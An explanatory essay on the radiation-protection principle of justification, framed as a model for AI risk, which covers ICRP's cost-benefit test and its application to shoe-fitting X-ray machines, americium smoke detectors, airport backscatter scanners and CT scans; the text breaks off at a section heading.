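# The justification principle in radiation protection as a model for accepting AI risk

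## What the justification principle requires

Radiation protection is the body of science, guidance and law that aims to limit the harm ionising radiation does to people. It covers hospital X-rays, nuclear power stations, radioactive sources in industry and land contaminated by accidents. As in other kinds of safety regulation, regulators consider how far the operator can reduce the risk and the most that any one person may have to bear. But they must first consider whether the activity does more good than harm. Specialists call this test justification, and an activity that fails it should not go ahead, however well its operator controls the dose. Artificial intelligence raises a similar question, since a company that releases a powerful model may expose people to risks they did not choose, in return for benefits that may not reach them.

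The test comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity that an international congress of radiologists created in 1928. Its members are mostly doctors, biologists and physicists. It cannot make law, but virtually all international standards and national regulations on radiation are based on its recommendations. The current general recommendations, Publication 103, date from 2007.

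### Radiation, dose and the missing threshold

Ionising radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. It includes X-rays, gamma rays and fast particles such as the alpha particles that plutonium emits. In living tissue, the most important damage is to DNA. Cells have trouble repairing complicated breaks in both strands of the molecule, and a faulty repair may leave a mutation that contributes to a cancer many years later.

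The basic measure of radiation dose, the gray, is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue, but a gray of alpha particles does much more damage than a gray of X-rays. The sievert (Sv) adjusts for this difference. ICRP's *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977), usually called Publication 26, weights absorbed energy from alpha particles twenty times as heavily as absorbed energy from X-rays. It also weights each organ by its sensitivity, so that a dose to the lungs can be compared with a dose to the whole body. A sievert is a large dose, so most practical figures are in millisieverts (mSv), thousandths of a sievert. By the 1977 figures, natural radiation gives most human tissues roughly 1 mSv a year, and ten times that or more in a few places. ICRP's recommended limit for a member of the public is also 1 mSv a year, on top of the natural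 dose.

Radiation harms people in two ways. Large doses kill so many cells that a tissue stops working properly, causing injuries such as skin damage, cataracts and sterility. These injuries occur only above a threshold dose, and ICRP judges that doses up to about 100 milligrays don't impair any tissue's function in a way a doctor would notice. Radiation can also cause cancer, which a larger dose makes more likely but not more severe. Nobody can tell a cancer caused by radiation from one that would have arisen anyway. Evidence from animals puts heritable disease in the same class as cancer, although no one has shown it directly in the children of exposed people.

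Cancer risk at low doses is hard to estimate. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with 47 years of follow-up in the mortality data behind the 2007 recommendations. To estimate the risk from the small doses of ordinary life, ICRP uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that below about 100 mSv, added risk is proportional to added dose, however small the dose. ICRP also halves the risk per unit of dose found at high doses, because experiments suggest that small or slow doses do less damage. This gives a risk of 5.7% per sievert, of which 5.5 points are for cancer and 0.2 for heritable disease. Ten extra millisieverts would therefore add about 0.057 percentage points to a person's risk. The figure is averaged over all ages and both sexes and weighted for severity, so it measures detriment, the expected harm to health, rather than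 the number of cases.

ICRP calls the linear no-threshold model plausible and prudent, but concedes that evidence to verify it is unlikely to be found. The French academies argued in 2005 for a practical threshold instead. Exaggerating radiation risk can also cause harm because, as ICRP pointed out in 1977, it can push people towards a more dangerous alternative.

Still, the model changes what a dose limit means. Suppose that cancer did have a threshold at, say, 10 mSv a year. A regulator could set a limit safely below it and enforce that limit without asking why people were receiving the dose. Protection worked somewhat like this into the 1950s. ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) describes a tendency in those years to treat compliance with the limits as good enough, when the limits served mainly to prevent visible injuries other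 than cancer. The model assumes no threshold, and ICRP (1983), in a report on cost-benefit analysis, drew out the consequences: equal increments of dose add equal risk whatever the person has received before, and further protection can in principle always lower the risk. A limit then marks the most that anyone may have to bear. A dose below it still carries some risk, and the justification principle requires that somebody be able to give a reason for it. The principle applies even if the model is wrong, provided nobody can rule out harm at low doses.

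### Three principles, in order

Justification is the first of three principles of radiation protection. ICRP's 2007 wording is "Any decision that alters the radiation exposure situation should do more good than harm." The second principle, optimisation, requires keeping the chance of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), given economic and social factors. The third limits the total dose one person may receive from regulated sources. This limit does not apply to patients, because capping their dose could make their diagnosis or treatment less effective.

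Justification comes before optimisation and dose limits. ICRP intends optimisation for situations already judged to be justified, and its online reference, ICRPaedia, quotes the same condition for dose limits. ALARA therefore takes the activity as given and addresses only how to carry it out. If the radiation from a product served no purpose, a manufacturer would have no case for selling it, even after cutting the dose to a thousandth of the limit.

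In practice, justification and optimisation overlap. Judging whether an activity does more good than harm requires some idea of the doses it will cause, and those depend on the protection its operator installs. In 1977, ICRP therefore wanted activities to be compared only after their protection had been optimised. Justification comes first in priority more than in time, because good protection cannot make up for a missing justification.

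Dose limits exist because the other two principles work with totals, which can hide how benefits and doses are distributed. An activity might benefit a whole city while one village receives the dose. ICRP held in 1977 that cost-benefit analysis was legitimate only if no individual's detriment exceeded an acceptable level, and that the limits should apply whatever the analysis showed. Medicine is the exception because the patient receives both the benefit and the dose. ICRP's *Task Group 124*, which is reviewing how to apply the justification principle, recounts that ICRP leaves medical justification mostly to the profession, at three levels ranging from medical radiation in general to the individual patient.

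ICRP has reworded the first principle since introducing it in 1977, when it read "no practice shall be adopted unless its introduction produces a positive net benefit". A practice is an activity that can increase people's exposure, so the rule covered new sources of radiation but gave little guidance on existing contamination. In 1990 ICRP formally distinguished practices from interventions, which reduce exposure. The 2007 wording covers both, because decisions to build a reactor and decisions to clean up a contaminated site both alter the exposure situation.

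The 2007 wording of the principle is plainer but no less strict. The headline statement no longer mentions a positive net benefit, but the explanatory text still requires one, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Justification of Practices Including Non Medical Human Imaging* still states the principle in those terms. The 2007 version also widened the range of decisions that need justifying.

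### The balance as a sum

The 1977 recommendations also express the balance as an equation:

B = V − (P + X + Y)

The ICRP used cost-benefit analysis mainly to work out how much protection is reasonable. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Radiation Protection*, published by Ahmed and Daw in the IAEA's bulletin in 1980, applied it directly to justification and held that a practice cannot be justified if its net benefit, B, is negative. The terms are listed below, with invented figures for a small example.

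| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Gross benefit of the practice to society | $40 million |
| P | Cost of production, leaving out radiation protection | $30 million |
| X | Cost of the chosen level of protection | $2 million |
| Y | Cost of the detriment that remains at that level | $2.85 million |
| B | Net benefit | $5.15 million |

To illustrate Y, suppose the practice gives 100,000 people 0.1 mSv each. Multiplying the two gives a collective dose of 10 person-sieverts. At a risk of 5.7% per sievert, that means 0.57 expected cases, weighted for severity. The added risk to each person is about 1 in 175,000.

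The 0.57 weighted cases must be converted to money before they can enter the equation. In 1983, ICRP wrote the main part of this cost as Y = αS, where S is the collective dose and α is the money value of one person-sievert, set by the decision maker. If the decision maker would pay $5 million to prevent one weighted case, α is $285,000 and Y is $2.85 million. In millions of dollars, B = 40 − (30 + 2 + 2.85) = 5.15, so the practice passes because B is positive.

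The result is much more sensitive to V than to the price of a case. That price would have to rise from $5 million to about $14 million before Y cancelled out the surplus. But if the true benefit is $34 million instead of $40 million, an error of 15%, B falls to minus $0.85 million and the practice fails. Errors of that size are easy to make about a product nobody has sold yet, and the party that knows most about V will often be the one seeking permission.

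Ahmed and Daw worried more about Y. They observed that P and X are easy to express in money, while V may contain parts that are hard to quantify. They considered valuing Y the most problematic step and probably the most controversial, and they saw no prospect of a universal value for α. In the 1983 report, the full version of Y has a second component for the anxiety of exposed people and the restrictions that exposure brings. ICRP did not expect this component to rise linearly with dose, and Ahmed and Daw thought national authorities should settle its value. They also wanted the value judgements throughout the analysis to reflect the views of different parts of the public.

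The same calculation shows how justification and optimisation differ. Suppose an extra $1 million of shielding would halve everyone's dose. This would reduce Y by about $1.4 million, so ALARA would require the shielding even though the practice was already justified without it. Spending another $1 million to halve the dose again would reduce Y by only about $0.7 million, so optimisation would not require it. The operator is entitled to impose the remaining dose because the practice is justified.

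### Small doses to many people

ICRP warns against taking a figure such as 0.57 to mean that the practice will probably give somebody cancer. With larger populations, the same arithmetic yields thousands of predicted deaths. For public health planning, ICRP considers it inappropriate to calculate hypothetical cases from very small doses that large numbers of people receive over very long periods. The lower end of the dose-response line is an assumption, and applying it to a hundred million people adds no evidence that it is correct.

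A collective dose also does not show how the dose is distributed. Ten person-sieverts may be 10 mSv to each of 1,000 people or 0.001 mSv to each of 10 million. Y is the same in both cases, but on the linear model each person's risk is about 1 in 1,750 in the smaller group and about 1 in 17.5 million in the larger one. ICRP recommends breaking such totals down by who receives the dose, where and when. It also allows decision makers to give less weight to very low doses and to doses in the distant future, provided they openly show how they did so.

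The no-threshold model is the reason small doses need justifying, which is in some tension with ICRP's advice against adding them up. ICRP suggested a way to handle this in its 1977 recommendations. It remarked that extending the line down to low doses may be enough to give an upper limit on the risk, which can then be weighed against the benefit. On that reading, Y is an upper limit rather than a forecast. If B is positive even so, as in the example, doubts about low doses do not change the conclusion. If B turns negative only because of a vast number of tiny doses, the calculation does little to settle whether the practice is justified.

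The ceiling can change, though, as risk estimates are revised. Ahmed and Daw used a total of 1.65% per sievert, from the 1977 estimates of fatal cancer and of severe hereditary effects in the first two generations. The comparable figure was 7.3% in the 1990 recommendations and 5.7% in those of 2007. Part of the rise comes from counting more kinds of harm, but ICRP also gives upward revisions of the risk as one reason for its 1990 overhaul. At these rates, the estimate for ten person-sieverts would have been about 0.17 cases in 1980 and 0.73 a decade later. ICRP accordingly treats a justification as provisional, and new information or technology may be grounds for re-examining it.

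### Why a positive balance is enough

ICRP requires only that B be above zero. It considers the search for the best available alternative to be beyond the responsibility of radiation protection authorities, because the consequences of an activity go far beyond radiation and the radiation detriment may be a small part of them. In the example, Y makes up about 8% of the costs. ICRP's reasoning is sensible within its scope, since choosing between a reactor and a wind farm means comparing electricity prices, land, reliability and much else on which a radiation specialist has no special authority.

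ICRP was once less restrained. In 1977, it said its system aimed to ensure that no source of exposure was unjustified in relation to its benefits "or those of any available alternative", although it declined to discuss how to compare practices. In its 1983 report, ICRP stated more bluntly that, in cost-benefit analysis, an option is preferred only if its net benefit exceeds that of the next best alternative.

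The two standards can give opposite results. Suppose a radiation-free method would do the same job as the practice in the example, with a net benefit of $9 million. The radiation practice still has a net benefit of $5.15 million, so it passes the 2007 test. It fails the 1983 rule, and rightly, because choosing it would leave society $3.85 million worse off and expose 100,000 people for no good reason. Leaving the comparison of alternatives to others is harmless only if they actually make it. ICRP expects governments or national authorities to judge whether a practice is justified, often after public consultation and with radiation protection as one input among several. They should aim for an overall benefit to society in the broadest sense, which need not mean a benefit to each individual. ICRP's test does not require them to compare alternatives, so an authority could follow the recommendation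 fully without doing so.

### Planned, existing and emergency situations

The example so far is what ICRP calls a planned exposure situation, in which a person or company deliberately introduces a source of radiation and operates it. The source is under control, protection can be designed in advance, and the activity must be justified before it begins.

An existing exposure situation is already there when the authorities decide what to do about it. The usual example is radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, and another is land still contaminated long after an accident. An emergency exposure situation is unexpected and calls for urgent action. It can begin with an accident at a working plant or a malicious act. One site can pass through all three kinds of situation. A reactor starts as a planned situation, an accident turns it into an emergency, and the contaminated ground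 is an existing situation for decades afterwards.

The principle is the same in each case, but it applies to a different decision. In an emergency, the exposure has already begun, so what needs justifying is the protective action, such as moving people out of their homes or banning local food. ICRP notes that any decision to reduce doses has some disadvantages. The dose avoided now counts as a benefit. At the price in the example, an action that spared a population 10 person-sieverts would be worth $2.85 million in avoided detriment. If it did more damage than that in other ways, it would fail the test even though it lowered the dose.

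Dose limits do not apply here, since they cover only planned situations. ICRP instead uses reference levels, and the authorities should not plan to let people remain exposed to doses above them. Reference levels go no higher than 100 mSv, received at once or over a year. ICRP would accept a higher dose only in extreme circumstances, such as saving life or preventing a disaster.

### From recommendation to law

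ICRP can only make recommendations, but in the European Union the principle binds governments through Article 5 of Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which requires member states to base their law on justification, optimisation and dose limitation. For existing and emergency situations, the article keeps ICRP's language that decisions should do more good than harm. The language for new practices is weaker. It requires only that decisions be taken "with the intent to ensure" that the individual or societal benefit outweighs the health detriment the practice may cause.

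If a practice turns out to do more harm than good, it was not justified under ICRP's wording, but the decision to allow it may still have been lawful under the directive's, as long as the officials who made it intended the benefit to be larger. One argument for the directive's wording is that authorities have to decide before the benefits arrive and cannot guarantee their forecasts. But a duty about intentions is much easier to meet than a duty about results, and anyone who challenges a decision has to attack what the officials were thinking and the evidence they had when they made it.

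The two sides of the comparison have also changed. ICRP's equation subtracts the costs of production and protection from the benefit, along with the health detriment, whereas Article 5 weighs the benefit against health detriment alone. In the earlier example, with the lower benefit of $34 million, ICRP's equation gives a net loss of $0.85 million, so the practice fails. Read literally, Article 5 compares the $34 million with a health detriment of $2.85 million, so the practice passes easily, unless an authority reads "benefit" as already net of costs.

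## Consumer products and airport body scanners

### The shoe-fitting fluoroscope

For about fifty years, shoe shops in the United States and several other countries X-rayed their customers' feet. The shoe-fitting fluoroscope was a wooden cabinet about 1.2 metres tall, with an opening near the floor for the customer's feet. Three viewing ports at the top let the customer, a parent and the salesman watch the toes move inside the new shoes. ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, a museum page from an American research consortium, traces newspaper advertisements for the machine back to September 1920. The Wisconsin Historical Society puts the number of machines in American shops by the late 1940s at nearly 10,000.

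Customers using a shoe-fitting fluoroscope stood almost directly on top of its X-ray tube. ORAU's *What Is a Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope* describes a 50-kilovolt tube behind one millimetre of aluminium, with a timer usually set to 20 seconds. A 1948 Detroit study, reported in America Comes Alive's *X-Ray Shoe-Fitting Machine*, measured 16 to 75 roentgens a minute at the feet. One roentgen is roughly 10 milligrays in soft tissue, so a 20-second exposure gave the feet about 50 to 250 milligrays. ICRP expects no noticeable loss of function in any tissue below about 100 milligrays, and the upper figure is well above that.

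The Harvard School of Public Health measured 12 machines in 1949 and found that radiation reached the whole body of the customer, the parent and the salesman, who stood near the machine every working day. Radiation also leaked through the cabinet walls. According to The Road Home's *Forty Years of X-Ray Vision in Port Angeles, WA* (2018), someone sitting in the waiting chairs could receive the permissible daily dose in an hour.

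Shops claimed that the machine gave a better fit, especially for children. A sales pitch quoted by the SPARK Museum argued that a child's soft foot will squeeze into almost any shoe and the child cannot tell whether it fits: "That's why we insist upon fitting children's shoes by X-ray." The worry was reasonable, but a salesman could also measure the foot and press a thumb against the toe of the shoe. The machine's benefit was only what it added to these checks, probably very little. Open Oregon's *Radiation History in the U.S*, a textbook chapter, calls the machines mostly a gimmick to generate sales. Shops and manufacturers profited from them, but a sale that one shop wins from another does not benefit society, so it adds nothing to V, the gross benefit in ICRP's equation.

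The first official response was to limit the dose. In 1946 the American Standards Association set a maximum of 2 roentgens to the feet per five-second exposure and 12 exposures a year for a child, for a total of 24 roentgens. The strongest Detroit machine would have delivered 25 roentgens in one 20-second exposure. In 1955 the National Committee on Radiation Protection recommended no more than 1.5 roentgens a year for people under 18, which even the weakest Detroit machine would have exceeded in six seconds. Such limits leave open whether a shop has any good reason to X-ray a child.

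States were slow to ban shoe-fitting X-ray machines. Milwaukee regulated them in 1950, and by 1953 the Food and Drug Administration was advising shops not to use them on children. Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them in 1957, 37 years after the first advertisements. The Wisconsin Historical Society counts 34 states with bans by 1960, while Lawrence (2008) gives 33 by 1970, with severe restrictions in the rest. Some of the states with restrictions allowed only licensed physicians to operate the machines, which must have removed most of their appeal to shoe shops. Open Oregon places the last recorded machine in Boston in the early 1970s.

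The Wisconsin Historical Society thinks shoe-fitting fluoroscopes were already disappearing because they had begun to put off well-informed customers, so regulation may not have been the main cause of their decline. That took a long time because customers had little information. Scientists understood the dangers of radiation in theory, but Wisconsin 101's *The Rise and Fall of Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscopes* notes that nobody had data on exposure in shoe shops until the late 1940s. Shops could run the machines for almost thirty years without producing evidence of the dose or the benefit.

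Lawsuits gave customers little protection from shoe-fitting X-ray machines. Weisberger (1957), in *Fluoroscopic X-Ray Shoe Fitting Devices*, thought an injured customer would find it virtually impossible to prove negligence. Voluntary restraint may also have failed. ORAU repeats, with some doubt, a story that radiologists in the 1920s asked Clarence Karrer, an early maker, to stop selling the machines because they lowered the dignity of the profession. In this account, Karrer agreed, but another employee of his family's firm then left and patented the device.

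### The americium smoke detector

An ionisation smoke detector also brings radiation into everyday life, but its benefit is much easier to defend. It contains a tiny amount of americium-241, which emits alpha particles. These knock electrons off air molecules between two electrodes, so a small current flows. When smoke enters, its particles capture the charged molecules and slow them down, which reduces the current and triggers the alarm. The alpha particles travel only about four centimetres in air, so they are a hazard only to someone who swallows or inhales the source.

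The amount of americium in smoke detectors has fallen greatly. *Environmental Assessment of Ionization Chamber Smoke Detectors Containing Am-241* (Belanger, Buckley and Swensen, 1979) records about 80 microcuries in the first model that Americans could own without a licence, in 1969, and about 3 in the average home detector of 1978. Most units sold today have 1 microcurie (37,000 radioactive decays a second) or less. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Smoke Detectors* puts the dose to a person with two such units at home below 0.02 microsieverts a year, which is one fifty-thousandth of ICRP's annual limit for a member of the public.

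Belanger and colleagues' study for the NRC is close to a full justification assessment. They followed the 14 million home smoke detectors sold in 1978 from the factory through ten years of use to the landfill or incinerator. They estimated a collective dose of 11 person-sieverts and about 0.1 fatal cancers among the 21 million people the detectors would serve. To estimate the benefit, they considered that fires killed 7,500 to 12,000 Americans a year, about 70% of them at home, and that detectors might prevent 41% to 89% of the deaths in homes. They concluded that detectors would save between 15,000 and 51,000 lives for each fatal cancer. Given their estimate of 0.1 cancers, that is roughly 1,500 to 5,100 lives over the ten years.

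Both sides of the ratio are uncertain. The 41% comes from a Canadian review of house fires in Ontario, and Belanger and colleagues conceded that any estimate of deaths prevented is partly subjective. Risk estimates have also risen since then. At ICRP's 2007 rate of 5.7% per sievert, 11 person-sieverts would cause about 0.63 weighted cases instead of 0.1. But even with the lowest estimate of the benefit and this higher risk, the detectors save about 2,400 lives per weighted case.

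The detectors' purpose had also changed. OECD NEA's *Recommendations for ionization chamber smoke detectors in implementation of radiation protection standards* notes that they had mainly protected property until makers began designing them for private homes. The same radioactive source then provided a much larger benefit, which is one reason to justify each use separately rather than the device as a whole.

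The harder comparison is with a detector that uses no radiation. A photoelectric detector shines a light across a small chamber and sounds the alarm when smoke scatters the light onto a sensor. It responds sooner to smouldering fires, while the ionisation type responds sooner to flames. Early photoelectric models used light bulbs that lasted only one to three years, but by 1979 light-emitting diodes had largely solved that problem. Belanger and colleagues judged the two types comparable at saving lives, with perhaps a slight advantage for ionisation because minutes matter more in a fast fire. They gave typical prices of $20 for a photoelectric detector and $12 for an ionisation one.

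At those prices, replacing all 14 million detectors would have cost $112 million to avoid 0.1 fatal cancers, or more than $1 billion per cancer. Even at the higher modern risk estimate, the cost would be about $180 million per cancer, so the ionisation detector was clearly the better buy.

That conclusion depends on the price gap. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that society would pay $5 million to prevent one weighted case. The detriment from 14 million detectors is then worth about $3.1 million, or 22 cents each. If the two types work equally well and the photoelectric one costs less than 22 cents extra, it is the better choice. The ionisation detector would still have a very large net benefit compared with having no detector, and would still pass ICRP's test, which does not require the best alternative, even though using radiation would add no net benefit over the photoelectric type.

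How well a detector detects fires matters far more than either number. A detector that saved 1% fewer lives would result in at least 15 more deaths over the ten years, many times the expected harm from americium. Anyone who wants to switch because of the radiation therefore has to be very sure that the substitute detects fires as well.

The health physicist Karl Z. Morgan did want to switch. He conceded that the risk to any one person was small, but argued that across a large population the detectors would cause the unnecessary loss of many lives, and likened them to shoe-fitting machines and luminous watch dials. His claim that many people would die is hard to reconcile with an estimate of less than one case per 14 million detectors. His claim that the deaths would be unnecessary is stronger, because it holds for any number of cases above zero if an equally good substitute costs no more.

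The market has since moved partly in Morgan's direction. In Britain, the Fire Industry Association (FIA) reports that alternatives and stricter rules on radioactive materials are reducing sales of ionisation detectors. Its *Ionisation Chamber Smoke Detectors* (2020) points to combined smoke and heat detectors and carbon monoxide detectors, which detect certain fires better than photoelectric ones and so replace americium detectors in some uses. In the United States, the NRC still describes the ionisation type as the most common and justifies it by comparing lives saved with radiation risk, without mentioning the photoelectric alternative.

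### Uses ruled out in advance

Few products get an assessment as thorough as the smoke detector's. International standards presume that some uses of radiation are unjustified, instead of weighing their benefits and harms. The IAEA's *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2014), known as the Basic Safety Standards or GSR Part 3 and co-sponsored by seven other international organisations, lists these uses. The table gives the list's key wording.

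| Use | Status | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding radioactivity to "food, feed, beverages, cosmetics or any other commodity or product" that people swallow, inhale, absorb or apply | "deemed to be not justified" | Justified medical uses |
| "the frivolous use of radiation or radioactive substances" in goods "such as toys and personal jewellery or adornments", where it adds radioactivity | "deemed to be not justified" | None |
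| Imaging people "as a form of art or for publicity purposes" | "deemed to be not justified" | None |
| Imaging people to detect theft | "shall be deemed to be not justified" | None |
| Imaging people for employment, legal or health insurance purposes without a clinical reason | "shall normally be deemed to be not justified" | Exceptional circumstances, if the government or regulator agrees to consider the case |
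| Imaging people to find smuggled goods | "shall normally be deemed to be not justified" | Exceptional circumstances, as above |
| Imaging people to find objects that could serve a crime threatening national security | "shall be justified only by the government" | No presumption either way |

The first two entries cover deliberately adding a radioactive substance and activation, which means making a material radioactive by irradiating it. A footnote allows brief activation that leaves no extra radioactivity in the finished product, so ports can still scan food cargo. Natural traces below a set level do not count as additions. In its guide to the standards, the IAEA classes anything worn on the body as jewellery if its radioactive substance is only decorative, and gives the example of a brooch coloured with uranium.

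An official can apply that rule by asking what the uranium is for. Weighing the brooch's benefits against its risks would mean putting a value on its colour, and the guide says regulators are badly placed to do this. They have to be competent at assessing radiation harm but are unlikely to have any special skill in assessing benefits, so their decisions may reflect personal taste. For ordinary cases, the guide recommends an advisory body of consumers, manufacturers, academics and officials, which should settle its criteria before it sees a particular product. A flat exclusion avoids this elaborate process for a product as minor as a brooch, but it occasionally bans something people would have enjoyed at trivial risk.

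Regulators exempt many very weak sources from licensing, but the guide limits these exemptions to practices that are already justified, so a manufacturer cannot get an unjustified radioactive toy exempted by showing that its dose is tiny. Deciding early whether a product is justified can also avoid the costs and risks of withdrawing it later, including those for people who already own it. Under the guide, regulators should examine these costs and risks before revoking an approval.

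Flat rules still leave borderline cases. Some jewellers sell gemstones irradiated to change their colour, and even under an outright ban on radioactive jewellery, somebody has to check that the stones have been stored until their radioactivity has died down. An IAEA leaflet on consumer products reports that skin burns from stones released too early are not uncommon.

The list also does not clearly cover the shoe-fitting fluoroscope. The entry on consumer products would not apply, because the machine left no radioactivity in the shoes. The entry on publicity might apply, but the shop would reply that it used the machine to fit shoes, and a regulator would then still have to weigh the benefit.

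### Backscatter scanners at airports

Airport scanners fall under the last entry in the table, so a government must make the judgement itself. A backscatter scanner sweeps an X-ray beam over a standing passenger and forms an image from the X-rays that scatter back. The IAEA's case study gives the dose as 0.05 microsieverts per scan. Passengers normally have one scan of the front and one of the back, for a total of 0.1 microsieverts. Cosmic rays give an airline passenger about 3 microsieverts an hour, so the two scans add about as much radiation as two minutes of flying. A passenger screened 200 times in a year would receive 20 microsieverts, a fiftieth of ICRP's annual limit for the public.

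The total looks larger because there are so many passengers. Airports were handling more than 5 billion a year when the IAEA wrote its case study. Scanning all of them would give a collective dose of 500 person-sieverts a year, which at 5.7% per sievert is about 28 weighted cases. With doses this small, that is an upper limit. At $5 million a case, the detriment would be worth about $140 million a year, or just under 3 cents per passenger.

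The benefit would not need to be large to offset the radiation harm. Preventing the loss of one airliner with 285 people aboard every ten years would be enough, leaving aside the cost of machines and staff, the delays and the intrusion on privacy. But the scanners would have to prevent an attack that metal detectors, pat-downs and intelligence work would have missed.

Nobody has shown that airport body scanners improve security. Governments became interested in them after 25 December 2009, when a passenger on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit tried to detonate explosive powder hidden under his clothing. The IAEA lists better flight security, deterrence and passenger confidence among the "obvious benefits", but gives no estimate of attacks prevented. It also notes that the scanner images only the surface of the body, so it would miss a weapon hidden inside. In 2014, the agency knew of no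 published study justifying the use of the scanners, although several airports were already trying them.

The same guide describes a 2004 assessment by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, of X-ray and gamma-ray scanners for finding people hidden in lorries. The Home Office valued a person-sievert at £50,000 for workers and £20,000 for the public, and calculated a health cost of £1,012 a year per scanner. Since it valued a life at £1.6 million, a scanner would cover that cost by saving one stowaway from suffocation about every 1,600 years. This calculation is much more explicit than anything published for airports, although it left out the price of the equipment and whatever the stowaways lost by being found.

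Airline passengers are among those who benefit from safer flights, but they have little choice about the dose. In 1969, long before backscatter machines existed, ICRP disapproved of X-raying people for crime or customs purposes. Two years later, after a series of hijackings, it accepted that X-raying some airline passengers could be justified, at up to 10 microsieverts each. Under the plan it considered, only people on whom other methods had found unexplained objects would be X-rayed, and they could choose a body search instead. Backscatter machines cut the dose to a hundredth of that limit, which made it practical to scan everyone.

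The IAEA guide separates three decisions to prevent that kind of drift. A government first decides whether X-ray screening at airports is justified in principle, then whether it is justified at a particular airport, and then which passengers should go through it. Using it at the entrance to a public building would need a new decision. The guide also calls for particular attention to children and pregnant women.

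ICRP gave its own detailed advice in Publication 125, *Radiological Protection in Security Screening* (Cool, Lazo and colleagues, 2014). The publication calls the use of ionising radiation on people for security an exceptional circumstance that nobody should presume to be justified. It advises the decision maker to define the threat, consider how well the technology meets it, allow for people who are screened often, and review the decision periodically because threats and technologies change quickly. It is less strict than the IAEA about children and pregnant women, and considers special measures for them unnecessary if the operator follows the rest of the advice.

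By then Europe and the United States had acted. Both could use millimetre-wave scanners, which form an image from radio waves reflected off the body and use no ionising radiation. The European Parliament had blocked an early attempt by the European Commission to regulate body scanners because of concerns about health, privacy and data protection. In November 2011 the Commission permitted body scanners for airport screening, but only those that do not use ionising radiation. It said it excluded X-ray scanners to protect passengers' health. The Czech nuclear safety office and the German Federal Office for Radiation Protection also considered X-ray scanners unjustified. The Czech office rejected the licence applications it received, and the German office announced that it would do the same.

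In the United States, the deciding issue was privacy. Early scanners of both types showed security staff revealing images of passengers' bodies. Congress then required software that marks suspicious objects on a generic outline of a person. Millimetre-wave machines already had it, but Rapiscan, which made the backscatter machines, could not supply a working version in time. The Transportation Security Administration removed the backscatter machines from airports in 2013. The IAEA records this as a suspension until the software was ready. No official had found the dose unacceptable, and the decision did not bar the machines from returning once the software worked.

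Europe made its decision on health grounds and the United States on privacy grounds, and neither gave cost as the reason. Both decisions were easier because millimetre-wave scanners were available as a substitute. Without them, the Commission would have had to give up body scanning altogether to avoid a radiation dose valued at a few cents per passenger.

### How much a substitute should count

International bodies disagree about how much weight to give alternatives. The World Health Organization took the strictest position in 1977, concluding that people should be irradiated for purposes unrelated to health only when no satisfactory alternative exists. The IAEA guide tells decision makers to consider alternatives, but not to reject a practice merely because one exists. According to the guide, an alternative usually has its own drawbacks and may not provide quite the same benefit, so decision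 makers should compare how well each method does the job.

Publication 125 is somewhere between the two. According to a paragraph quoted in Lazo (2013), a set of slides by one of the publication's authors, the decision on screening will "of necessity" include alternative techniques, but ICRP has no role in deciding whether they should take precedence. A government could therefore find millimetre-wave scanners just as good and still choose X-rays.

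The WHO's rule seems better for airport scanners. The IAEA's caution is right for smoke detectors, because a small loss of performance there would cause far more deaths than the radiation does. But nobody has shown that backscatter machines find more weapons than millimetre-wave ones. Unless someone does, the X-ray dose brings no benefit, and even 3 cents' worth of harm is too much to impose on a passenger. Passengers should at least be able to refuse it, and the Basic Safety Standards require operators to tell people that they can ask for a method without ionising radiation where one is available.

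Choosing the substitute also requires considering its risks. The German radiation protection office did this for non-ionising scanners and thought the science was too limited to support conclusions about their health effects. It therefore favoured passive scanners, which emit no radiation and detect only radiation already present.

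## CT scans

A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes X-ray images from many angles around the body, and a computer combines them into cross-sections. The dose is far larger than that from a smoke detector or an airport scanner. *Misleading concerns about computed tomography scans* (Moghanaki, Prosper and Aberle, 2025) puts the average for a low-dose chest scan at 2 mSv, which is 20,000 times what an airline passenger received from a pair of backscatter scans. But unlike most airline passengers, the patient who receives the dose also stands to gain personally from the scan, which ought to make it easier to weigh the benefit against the risk.

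### Who decides

ICRP divided medical justification into three levels in its Publication 73 (1996) and is now considering extending this structure beyond medicine. The most general level concerns whether radiation should be used in medicine at all. ICRP and the IAEA treat this as settled, so in practice nobody has to decide it.

The next level down concerns the procedure, such as whether a chest CT is a good way to look for lung cancer in heavy smokers. According to *The concepts of justification and optimisation and possible relation and relevance*, a report by the EU-funded consortium PrISMA, ICRP leaves this decision to professional bodies working with health and radiation authorities, while EU law makes each member state responsible for it. The answer can differ between countries, since a test that makes sense where a disease is common and money is plentiful may not make sense elsewhere.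 The decision also has to account for the dose to staff and the public. In *Justification of CT practices across Europe*, a 2022 survey of regulators and radiology societies in 30 countries, 77% of responses described new CT practices as regulated, but Belgium, Iceland and Portugal had no national system for justifying procedures.

The last decision is whether to scan the individual patient. The doctor responsible for the scan, usually a radiologist, decides beforehand in consultation with the doctor who requested it. They should check whether an earlier scan already provides the information they need, and whether anything about this patient changes the usual balance of benefit and risk for their condition. Legal responsibility lies with the hospital or clinic that performs the scan.

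Article 55 of the European directive requires a medical exposure to show "a sufficient net benefit", and whoever judges this must consider alternatives that use less radiation or none. This test is stricter than Article 5 of the same directive, which requires only that officials intend the benefit to outweigh the harm, and ICRP's general rule, which doesn't require a comparison with alternatives. A CT scan that does more good than harm can still fail the Article 55 test if an ultrasound would have been enough.

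Dose limits do not apply to patients because they would prevent scans that patients need. The low-dose chest scan delivers twice the annual limit for a member of the public, and even a much higher limit would eventually stop a doctor from scanning a seriously ill person who had already had several scans. The earlier doses are no reason to leave a new bleed undiagnosed, since on the linear no-threshold model they don't make the next scan any riskier.

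Exempting patients from dose limits leaves them more vulnerable to bad judgement. If a regulator wrongly approves a consumer product, the dose limit still caps the harm to any one person, but if a doctor wrongly orders a scan, the only remaining protection is the duty to keep its dose low.

### How many scans are unjustified

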